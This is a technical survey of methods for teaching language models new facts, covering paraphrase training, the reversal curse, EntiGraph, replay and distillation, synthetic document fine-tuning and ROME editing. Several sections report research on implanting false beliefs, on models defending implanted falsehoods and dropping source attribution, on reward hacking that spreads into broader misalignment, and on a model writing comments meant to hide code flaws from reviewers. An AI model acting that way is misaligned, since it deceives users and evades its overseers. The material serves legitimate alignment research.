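| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
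| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text stated it, when accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the text before it, including the birth date and the university. With five reworded, shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could identify every fact almost perfectly as soon as the person's name appeared. A question usually supplies only the name, so only facts linked to the name are much use for answering it.

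A model further trained only on Calder's press release may therefore complete the release's sentences with "David Osei" but still answer "Joan Pike" when asked who runs the company. A tester who prompts the model only with phrases from the release would miss this error.

These models were trained only on invented biographies, and a model pretrained on the web may start with an advantage. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for some people and only one for others, accuracy also improved for the people with one. Web text describes many people in varied ways, so it may teach a model to attach facts to names in general.

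However, the problem persists in pretrained models. Abonizio and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat, whose training data end in September 2022, on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and asked it 468 questions about them. Training on the articles alone improved its accuracy only modestly. Accuracy kept rising as they added rewritten versions, up to 40 per article. With rewrites in four styles (simple, encyclopedic, terse, and question-and-answer), the model came within a few points of the accuracy it had when given the right article in the prompt.

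Some of that gain may be due to the test itself. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the rewrites, so the question-and-answer rewrites may have resembled the test. Without the question-and-answer rewrites, the gain was smaller but still substantial. Plain paraphrases by Llama-2 itself worked about as well as GPT-4o's, which is useful for developers without access to a stronger model.

Average accuracy on seven general tests rose slightly after a little training, then tended to fall as the amount of training text grew. The early rise may come from the scoring method, which compares the probabilities of fixed answer options and may favour models that behave more like plain text predictors.

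### Facts that work in only one direction

Varied wording doesn't help if every version states the fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order. They also included other facts in both orders so the models could learn that such statements are reversible. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3 model.

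| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Models trained only on statements that put the director's name before the film were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one when asked who directed the film. They could easily reverse the statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores.

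The associative-memory formula that Kaplan and colleagues used to explain forgetting suggests a reason. Learning "the chief executive of Calder Instruments is David Osei" adds the term $u_{\text{Osei}}\,k_{\text{Calder}}^\top$ to the memory. Looking up Osei then gives

$$u_{\text{Osei}}\,(k_{\text{Calder}}^\top k_{\text{Osei}}),$$

which points to Osei again, not to Calder. The reverse question needs a separate term, $u_{\text{Calder}}\,k_{\text{Osei}}^\top$, and only text that mentions Osei before Calder adds it.

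Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem in GPT-4. When they asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent in 79% of cases. Given the parent's name, it identified the child in only 33% of 1,573 pairs, even with ten attempts at each. GPT-4 may have declined some questions to protect people's privacy, but Llama-1 base models, which had not been trained to do so, also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

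A model that says it doesn't know which company Osei runs has a gap in its knowledge, but it doesn't contradict itself. The risk is greater when a new fact replaces an old one. Pretraining may have taught the model to answer "Joan Pike" when asked who runs Calder, and "Calder" when asked which company Pike runs. New documents that always mention the company first could correct only the first answer. The model would then say that Osei runs Calder but, when asked about Pike, that she runs it. This is an inference from the results of Berglund and colleagues, who trained their models only on invented facts that didn't replace older ones.

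Newer models trained in the usual way have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B still scored close to 0% on reversed facts after next-token training. They then placed a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to supply the name with the description already in view. This raised reverse accuracy to 45% on the invented celebrities but only to 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy returned to 0%.

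Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside the models that had learned both directions for a link between the two. The internal activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored each direction separately, although these tests could have missed a more complex link. If so, a model that answers correctly in both directions could give contradictory answers after an update that changes only one of them.

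Developers can avoid much of the problem by changing the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text in normal order and again with the words reversed, leaving names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tests than models trained only on the normal order. For a small update, it is simpler to write some documents that begin with Osei and others that begin with the company, and to do the same for Pike's departure.

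### Turning a small collection into a large one

Yang and colleagues wanted text that varied in more than its wording. Their method, EntiGraph, works in two steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists the important people, places, concepts and other entities in it.
2. For each pair of entities, and for some groups of three, the language model writes a new text about how they are related in that document.

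For the Calder press release, one text might discuss Osei and Pike, another Pike and the board, and another Osei and his previous employer. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs, so even a short one can yield a lot of text.

EntiGraph, run with GPT-4 Turbo, expanded 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, about 350 times as many. Llama 3 8B was then trained on the expanded text and tested on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions.

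| Model | Without the source text | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| After EntiGraph training | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training on EntiGraph text improved the model's accuracy by 16.7 points, which is 80% of the 20.9 points that retrieval gave the original model. Adding retrieval to the trained model improved it further. Training on the original articles alone made the model slightly worse. Training on simple rephrasings helped, but accuracy rose more slowly with the amount of text than it did with EntiGraph.

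Yang and colleagues explain how rewriting can help when it adds no new information. If a document links A to B and B to C, a model that only memorises what it reads will learn those two links but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph eventually writes a text about A and C that states the link. Suppose each new text has a probability $a$ of stating a particular link. After $t$ texts, the chance that at least one has stated it is $1-(1-a)^t$. Averaging over links of different difficulty gives

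$$\text{accuracy}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu_k (1-a_k)^t\right),$$

where $p$ is the share of links already in the source, $C$ depends on how many others follow from it, and $\mu_k$ is the share of those with probability $a_k$. With $a = 1/1000$, a link has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 texts and a 95% chance within 3,000. The formula fits the measured curve well. It also implies a ceiling, because no number of texts can supply a fact that doesn't follow from the source, such as Pike's severance pay. If the writing model makes one up, training will treat it like any other fact.

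The experiment also gives some evidence about confabulation. After post-training the models, Yang and colleagues asked them to summarise articles from the title and author alone, and used GPT-4 to check each claim against the source. When they asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles made more false claims, but the number of important true claims barely rose. The EntiGraph model added important true claims with only a small increase in false ones.

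Their examples show how the errors differ. "Beach Scene" is a story about Purnie, an animal who can stop time and dies rescuing a group of explorers. The model trained on the original articles described it as a painting of people enjoying a day at the beach. The EntiGraph model got Purnie's name and power right but called him a boy and had him save the animals from the explorers. Anyone who looked up the story would notice the first model's mistake immediately, but readers are more likely to believe the second model's answer.

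The comparison didn't include a model that had the same post-training but wasn't trained on the documents, so it can't show whether continued pretraining made the model invent more.

### Training an assistant on company documents

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from October 2025, describes training Qwen3-8B, a model already trained as an assistant, on the company's internal documents. The company tested the model's knowledge with questions about the documents and its assistant behaviour with IF-eval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

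Thinking Machines had no access to Qwen3's pretraining data. For replay, it took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction examples, and had the original Qwen3-8B answer them. These answers preserved the model's chat behaviour better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, probably because they were closer to what the model would have written.

| Model | Internal questions | Instruction following |
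|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's score on internal questions but nearly halved its score for following instructions. Replay prevented most of that loss but also somewhat reduced the knowledge gained. No mixture fully preserved instruction following, not even one made up entirely of chat. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its behaviour as an assistant.

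Surprisingly, a model can get worse by training on its own answers. Thinking Machines suggests this happens because each batch is a small sample that differs slightly from the model's average behaviour. Every step therefore moves the model a little, after which the saved answers no longer quite match its behaviour.

In the last row, the updated model was repaired by self-distillation on its own replies to the Tulu 3 prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This stage used none of the company's documents, yet the score on internal questions rose from 36% to 41%. The teacher had scored only 18% on those questions, so the extra correct answers probably came from knowledge that the updated model had stored but had trouble using.

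The repaired model answers only 41% of the internal questions correctly, and the article doesn't report how often it declines the rest instead of answering falsely. Suppose that, of 100 questions, the original model answered 18 correctly and 30 falsely and declined 52, while the repaired model answers 41 correctly and 49 falsely and declines 10. Its score would have more than doubled, but it would also give 19 more false answers. The published scores are just as consistent with a repaired model that declines all 59 questions it can't answer, in which case employees relying on it would get no false answers to these questions.

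Restoring abstention could also be harder than restoring instruction following. The original model is a good teacher for formatting replies, but it lacks the facts the updated model has learned. If the repair included questions about the company, training the updated model to match the teacher's uncertainty could make it decline questions it can now answer.

### Using a teacher while the model reads

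Some developers use distillation from a stronger model during document training. The student learns from the stronger model's probabilities for each next token as well as from the text. Research from September 2026 found that this can slow the learning of facts.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) studies *mid-training*, a stage of next-token training on selected text between pretraining and post-training. The researchers started with a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 student model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 60 billion. The table shows average scores with a 7-billion-weight teacher.

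| Training | Reasoning after mid-training | Factual recall after mid-training | Factual recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 26.1% | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| Text and teacher | 36.1% | 29.0% | 27.4% |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7% | 29.3% | 28.2% |

Training with the teacher improved reasoning a great deal and lowered factual recall by 1.3 points. Post-training then erased the difference in recall, because the model trained on text alone lost more facts. The loss of recall from using a teacher is therefore small in this experiment. It could be larger for an update, which is meant to teach facts the teacher hasn't learned.

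The loss function shows why. He and colleagues combine the ordinary loss, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the forward KL divergence from the teacher, with weight $\alpha$. At a temperature of 1, the upward push on the score of the correct token is

$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,q - p,$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p$ is the student's. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and a student that gives the token almost no probability. If the teacher is 90% sure of it, the push is 0.95, nearly as strong as with text alone. If the teacher gives it almost no probability either, the push is only 0.5.

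By the start of mid-training, the student had already learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% of those in the fifth where the teacher was least certain. The teacher therefore gave little help on most of the facts the student still had to learn. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialized student, moderate distillation improved factual recall, because that student still had the easy facts to learn.

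Their remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where it is most certain and the plain text everywhere else. This makes sense for facts the teacher is unsure of, but could fail for facts that have changed. A teacher trained before March would be very sure that Calder's chief executive is Joan Pike. The method could then use the teacher's prediction for that token and train the student on the old name instead of the one in the document. The researchers also tried keeping the ordinary loss on every token, with almost the same results. That version would still train the student to some extent on the new name, "Osei". They didn't test either version on changed facts.

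### Abstention and confidence

None of these experiments reports how often a model abstained, or how well its confidence matched its accuracy, before and after training. The closest measure is Yang and colleagues' count of false claims. Their multiple-choice test couldn't detect a change in abstention, because its scoring discarded any response that didn't choose one of the four options.

There are two reasons to expect continued pretraining to cause some confabulation. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model only on biographies, and it became overconfident about people it had never seen. A model could also become familiar enough with names that documents mention in passing to guess about them.

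The effect probably depends on whether the starting point is a base model or a finished assistant. A base model rarely declines questions, so its behaviour after the update will depend largely on the post-training that follows. A finished assistant has already learned to decline some questions, and the update could undo this. Training on documents severely damaged Qwen3-8B's ability to follow instructions, and abstention may be just as fragile because it also comes at least partly from post-training.

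Replay might help guard against confabulation if a developer who already mixes in the assistant's own replies also included questions it correctly declined, leaving out any that the new documents answer. The Thinking Machines experiment would be a good place to test this, since it would only need to count false answers separately from refusals.

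## Synthetic documents and how deeply a model believes what they say

EntiGraph expands a short source, such as the press release about David Osei, by writing many new texts about its contents. Synthetic document fine-tuning starts from a description of a world in which the fact is true, and a language model then writes thousands of documents set in that world.

Researchers have used the method mainly to teach models false things for safety research, such as replacing a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon with harmless errors. Their experiments are also relevant to adding true facts, because they measure how thoroughly documents can change a model's answers and how little the change depends on whether the documents are correct.

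### From a description to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the fact holds, and extract a list of key facts from it.
2. Have a language model suggest types of document that might mention each key fact, such as news articles or textbooks.
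3. Expand each type into ideas for particular documents.
4. Write several documents for each idea.
5. Have the model criticise and revise each draft.
6. Train on the results by next-token prediction.

For Calder Instruments, the description would cover Pike's departure, the board's search and Osei's background. This detail keeps the documents from contradicting each other on points the fact alone leaves open.

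Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined the method and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. They used LoRA to train it on one claim at a time, with 40,000 documents per claim. Each set of documents came to 20 million tokens, at about 500 tokens per document, and cost roughly $80 to write with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model usually began to give the new answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

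The documents' consistency with the description mattered much more than their realism. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the drafts made a drastic difference. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had not received the description, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

Slocum and colleagues also tested variety by holding the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions produced them. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, but when a question relied on the fact without mentioning it, models trained on varied documents did far better than models trained on paraphrases of the description. This agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found about varied biographies.

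Training on documents doesn't always damage an assistant as badly as it did in the Thinking Machines experiment. Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores changed little on tests that included instruction following and short factual questions. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell sharply, which they blame on having to present each document as a chat reply.

### Keeping the fact out of unrelated answers

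A model trained only on the synthetic documents tends to bring up their subject where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues taught one model a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, in which the drug had excellent trial results and unanimous backing. The model could then mention Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in their priming experiments after only a few exposures to one text.

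Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject biases a model's internal activity strongly enough to reveal the subject. Slocum and colleagues saw the same bias when their models processed unrelated web pages. It probably arises because every training document is about the same subject, so a constant bias towards that subject helps the model predict the next token.

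Two changes reduce the problem. The first is to mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, here 40,000, so that the bias no longer always lowers the loss. The second is to begin each synthetic document with a fixed tag and leave the tag out of the loss. The model then learns to write about Relyvrio when it sees the tag, which never appears in normal use. What it learned about the drug still carries over to ordinary questions, without most of the tendency to mention it. The final models still mentioned the drug somewhat more often than the original model did.

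Slocum and colleagues also tried a penalty, like the one in self-distillation, that kept a small Qwen model's probabilities on the web pages close to the original model's. The penalty worked only at very high strengths, and less well than the tag.

The bias can also mislead a tester. Models trained without these precautions sometimes named the implanted claim when told that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. But they named it about as often when told that they had learned something true, so the answer reflected how prominent the subject had become rather than doubt about the claim.

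### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining, and they measure it in three ways. Their example is the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The model is given indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. It isn't asked about the baking temperature in any of them, but each answer depends on it.

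**Resistance to challenge.** In one test, the tester tells the model that it has just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, the tester asks it to find the error in a text that repeats the claim. In a third, another model argues against the claim over four turns of conversation.

**Internal representation.** A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, here to separate true statements from false ones. If the model believes the implanted claim, the probe should label that claim true and the original one false. A stricter *adversarial* probe is also trained on implanted facts, to find any signal that separates the false ones from genuine knowledge, and is then tested on a fact left out of its training.

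For the first two measures, a judge model decides which version of the world each answer fits. If $F$ answers fit the implanted version and $T$ fit the original one,

$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{F}{F+T}.$$

Ambiguous answers and refusals drop out of this fraction, which matters for events after the cutoff.

### Documents, prompts and AlphaEdit compared

Slocum and colleagues used three methods to implant 24 false claims of varying plausibility. They trained the model on documents, put the claim in the system prompt (using the most effective of 20 prompts written by Claude), or used AlphaEdit, an algorithm that rewrites one stored association at a time in the weights.

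Documents and prompts both led the model to use the claims in indirect tasks. When challenged, the prompted model often went back to its original answer, while the model trained on documents mostly didn't. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often changed one detail of the story and left the rest alone, which is likely to produce inconsistent beliefs. The test was hard for AlphaEdit because the researchers had to break a multi-paragraph story into single-sentence edits. Making more edits per claim didn't help.

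The results for documents varied with plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Used and defended; the adversarial probe caught none |
| Conceivable event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Used and defended; the adversarial probe missed three of five |
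| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly used and defended; the adversarial probe caught it |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used unevenly and sometimes dropped under scrutiny; the adversarial probe caught it |

The adversarial probe results come from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned 20 false and 20 true facts at once. A probe that flags a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be picking up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as using words of surprise far more often than web pages do.

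The probability the original model assigned to the implanted answer, relative to the true one, predicted fairly well whether the training would succeed. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

Slocum and colleagues wanted beliefs that last, so they count it as a failure that the prompted model dropped the false claim when pressed. Someone who cares about honesty could count it as a success, because the model could still produce the true answer.

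### Events after the cutoff

An honest update usually concerns something that happened after training ended, so the first row of the table matters most here. The model has learned nothing about such an event that would contradict the documents. Wang and colleagues taught models that a Jeju Air flight landed safely at Muan in December 2024, when it had crashed, and that President Trump announced a $5 billion project called Gateway, when he had announced the $500 billion Stargate. A model has little basis for distinguishing these false claims from real news.

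The high belief rates for such events slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the false version was often the more ordinary one and the original model already leaned towards it. In a real update, the true version is usually the surprising one, so the model leans against it at first. The Calder case is harder still, because the documents also have to displace Joan Pike. In that respect it resembles the second row of the table, where documents also did well.

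Wang and colleagues ran one test with true events. They collected real news about events after the training cutoff, wrote synthetic documents about the same events, and trained models on equal amounts of each. Models learned the events about as well from the synthetic documents as from the real news, and sometimes better. This is the most direct evidence that the method can be used to update a model with true information.

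#### Refusals fell from 50% to 20%

Slocum and colleagues report in a footnote that models often refused to answer questions about these events because the events fell after the cutoff. The original model refused about 50% of the time and the trained model about 20%. Wang and colleagues give the same figures.

The belief rate leaves out refusals, so it doesn't show this change. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 questions, 35 of the original model's 50 answers fit the implanted version, and 76 of the trained model's 80 do. The belief rate rises from 70% to 95%, but the number of answers giving the implanted version more than doubles, from 35 to 76. The 41 additional answers are correct if the documents were true and confabulations if they were false.

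Much of the drop in refusals probably reflects learning. A model trained on 40,000 documents about an event should answer questions about it, and the remaining 20% of refusals seem to show that the update was incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the original model also wrongly refused questions about some events *before* its cutoff because it misdated them.

If a model declines to answer because an event seems too recent, training it on thousands of documents dated January 2025 may lead it to treat that month as no longer too recent. It could then start guessing about everything else that happened that month. The reported figures don't show whether this happens, because they cover only questions about the events in the documents.

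A developer could find out by asking three kinds of question before and after the update:

- **The event itself**, such as who runs Calder Instruments. Refusals should fall.
- **Other events of the same months** that no training document mentions. Refusals should stay where they were.
- **Unpublished details of the event**, such as Pike's severance pay. Refusals should stay high.

If the model guessed more on either of the last two, it would have lost caution as well as gained a fact. For unpublished details, a few of the documents could state that the company never disclosed the severance figure. This might help by giving the model something true to say, but it is untested.

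### False documents teach as well as true ones

The procedure doesn't depend on the fact being true. The model learns whatever the documents agree on, and the only check is a person reviewing the description, which may not happen. For events after the cutoff, even the adversarial probe couldn't separate false implants from genuine knowledge, so a developer can't count on catching a mistake by inspecting the model afterwards.

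The model also doesn't seem to discount weak sources, although earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking documents more. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their documents in several ways. One version attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, another to invented ones, and a third to nobody. The model learned the claim equally well from all three. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. The documents within each version all agreed, so the experiment doesn't show which claim a model would learn if good and bad sources disagreed.

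Explicit warnings hardly helped either. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice listed exactly which parts were false. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. The model could recognise the documents as false when asked about them, but that didn't stop it from learning false claims during training. The only change that prevented learning for all the claims was training on conversations in which the system prompt told the model to *pretend* the claim was true.

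A developer therefore can't rely on labels in the training text. A model could learn the claims in a satirical article or a withdrawn press release even if a line at the top identifies it as such, so it is safer to leave the document out. The model that writes the synthetic documents can also introduce errors. A press release contains perhaps a dozen facts, and spreading them over thousands of documents can lead the model to make up quotations, sales figures and dates. When the update is meant to teach only true facts, each invention is a false statement, and some may recur often enough for the trained model to learn them. The revision step should compare every draft with the original announcement and remove anything that isn't there.

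Revision also has to treat the old fact differently when the new fact reflects a change over time. Wang and colleagues used revision partly to delete statements of the truth that the implanted claim was meant to replace, and in Slocum and colleagues' experiments the standard probe afterwards classified the original fact as false. That suits a correction, but Joan Pike did run Calder Instruments until March, and documents that never mention her could leave the model unable to say so.

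#### Arguing for the error

A model that has learned a false claim may defend it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that Kansas voters had narrowly passed a constitutional amendment on abortion in August 2022, when in fact 59% voted against it. The model was then told that it had just been trained on something false, but it repeated that the amendment had passed and added the invented margin of 52% to 48%. When a second model pointed out contradictions, the first explained them away with details from the training documents. A model that was given the same story in its prompt, rather than trained on it, gave the true result when warned.

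More reasoning made little difference to the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and asked it to look for contradictions. It switched between the true and false answers in at most 10% of cases. On the more plausible claims, most of those switches were from the true answer to the false one.

Outside evidence worked better. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But search results supporting the false version shifted the original model's beliefs about as much. The models were following the search results, which protects users only when those results are accurate.

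Given these results, it is risky to judge an update by asking the model whether it is sure, because a model can defend a false fact as confidently as a true one. Wang and colleagues recommend caution about using the method outside research. They advise any company that applies it to a widely used model to tell the model it has been trained this way and to announce the decision publicly.

### Using a claim in one task and rejecting it in another

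A model can use a false claim from its training documents in one test and reject it in another, so the word "belief" may suggest something too settled. After training on documents about inverse cube gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the true law when shown descriptions of both and asked which was right. Another model had learned that human reviewers always skip code below a certain kind of comment. It rejected this claim almost every time it compared it with the alternative, yet it sometimes wrote such comments when instructed to hide flaws in its code.

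*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results and argues that models have a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs, rather than crisp beliefs, and that different tests detect different tendencies. On this view, a single belief rate can be misleading even when the measurement is sound.

These splits occur mostly with claims that contradict basic knowledge, so a change of chief executive is less likely to produce one. Testers should still include practical tasks, because asking a model for the law of gravity and asking it to calculate an orbit could lead to opposite conclusions about what it believes, and users are more likely to ask for the calculation.

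A small experiment tested whether implanting a false claim in a model also changes related beliefs. It taught Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights three egregious falsehoods, including that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and used probes to estimate the probability the models assigned to related statements. The implanted claim became more credible every time. In the smaller model, the estimated probability of statements that would follow from the claim also rose, by 0.05 to 0.27. In the larger model, it rose by 0.16 for one claim and fell slightly for the other two, so that model often accepted a claim without accepting its consequences.

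The same training weakened the distinction between true and false statements on unrelated subjects. In the 8-billion-weight model, the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogue didn't change the gap, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so false content isn't the only possible cause. Each set held only 20 to 40 statements, and none of the runs taught a true new fact in the same style, which would be the most useful comparison for someone adding true facts to a model.

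### Beliefs that later training ignores

A developer may keep training a model after an update. Wang and colleagues found that further training on mathematics left implanted beliefs intact. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether an implanted belief also shapes what a model learns next.

In *reward hacking*, a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned more broadly, deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. Telling the model in its training prompts that such exploits are acceptable largely prevents the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

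After training on the documents, Llama 3.3 70B passed the usual tests of belief. It endorsed the idea, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate. But when it later learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

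A second set of documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a connection the model didn't already make. This time the documents did shape later training, and models that learned to reward hack gave more answers favoring that approach. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association that governs later learning but do not easily override an old one, even when the model's answers suggest that they have.

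The finding concerns attitudes to conduct in one model and one training environment, so it may not carry over to company appointments. If it does, the facts at risk are those that replace older ones. A model could name Osei in every test but keep its old association between Calder and Pike, which could influence what it learns from later documents. Repeating the update's tests after each further round of training would catch this if it affected the answers.

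### Believing whatever the prompt states

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace those runs with a single one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts and some true ones. Each document followed a tagged line in the prompt that stated its fact. They then put a claim the model had never seen into the same kind of line to test whether the model would treat it as its own knowledge.

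The model believed the synthetic documents more as the number of training facts grew. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, a rise of roughly 0.1 for each tenfold increase from 100 facts. When a user pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than those from a dedicated training run. The model did poorly on events after the cutoff in every test because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

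Sutradhar and Roger count a reply as belief only if the model acts on the claim and never names the prompt as its source. They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for leaving the source out. This measure suits their aim, which is to build test models for safety research rather than to improve deployed ones, but it favors the wrong behavior for an honest update. When the original model went along with a claim in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the claim came from, which is what a user should want from a model working from a press release. The trained model dropped the attribution and sometimes invented supporting authorities, dismissing the true account as out of date.

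They also compared their method with 25 models that had each learned one false fact from 10,000 documents. They asked the models whether real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and invented names such as "orrenite" were real or fictional. The single-fact models lost much of the original model's ability to tell them apart, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed in either case, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. All 25 models had learned falsehoods, so it is unclear whether documents about a true appointment would have the same effect. Asking an updated model about a few dozen made-up companies would be an easy way to check.

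## Editing single facts in the weights

Knowledge editing starts from a single sentence, such as "The chief executive of Calder Instruments is David Osei", and calculates a change to a few of the model's weight matrices. Synthetic document fine-tuning, by contrast, takes thousands of documents to teach a model one fact. The best-known editing methods, called *locate-and-edit*, find where the model stores a fact and overwrite it there. They usually change the targeted answer, at least in the standard tests, but they often leave facts that follow from it unchanged, and they alter some facts that should stay the same.

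### Where a model looks up a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it answered "Seattle". They then added random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model would probably fail to answer "Seattle". They ran the noisy prompt again, restoring the original activity at one layer and one token at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that location mattered for recalling the fact.

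Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle layer's activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that later attention layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

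### Overwriting one entry with ROME

The same paper introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing. It treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, $W$, as an associative memory like the one Kaplan and colleagues used to explain forgetting. The vector that enters $W$ as the model reads the last token of "Calder Instruments" is the company's key. The vector that leaves $W$ is its value, which carries what the layer contributes about the company. ROME has three steps:

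1. Compute the key $k_*$ by averaging the layer's activity for the name after about 50 short random pieces of text.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with "David Osei". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Calder Instruments is a", so that it goes on treating Calder as a company.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$ and other keys return nearly what they did before.

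The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value the layer now returns. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions are common among keys, and multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller along those directions. The denominator scales the change so that it closes the whole gap for Calder's key.

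Any other key $k'$ receives a fraction of the same gap:

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This value is 1 for Calder's own key and near zero for an unrelated one. For a similar company's key it falls in between, which is a form of the interference that fine-tuning causes.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements to edit into a model. Across 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one 100% of the time in the original wording and 96.4% in other wordings. For related subjects that should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

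The same experiment suggests that edited models will be overconfident. Before editing, the model assigned the true answer a probability only 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one. After editing, it assigned the false answer a probability 97.9 points higher than the true one, or 62.7 points higher when the prompt was reworded. Step 2 makes the new answer as probable as it can, regardless of how good the evidence for it is.

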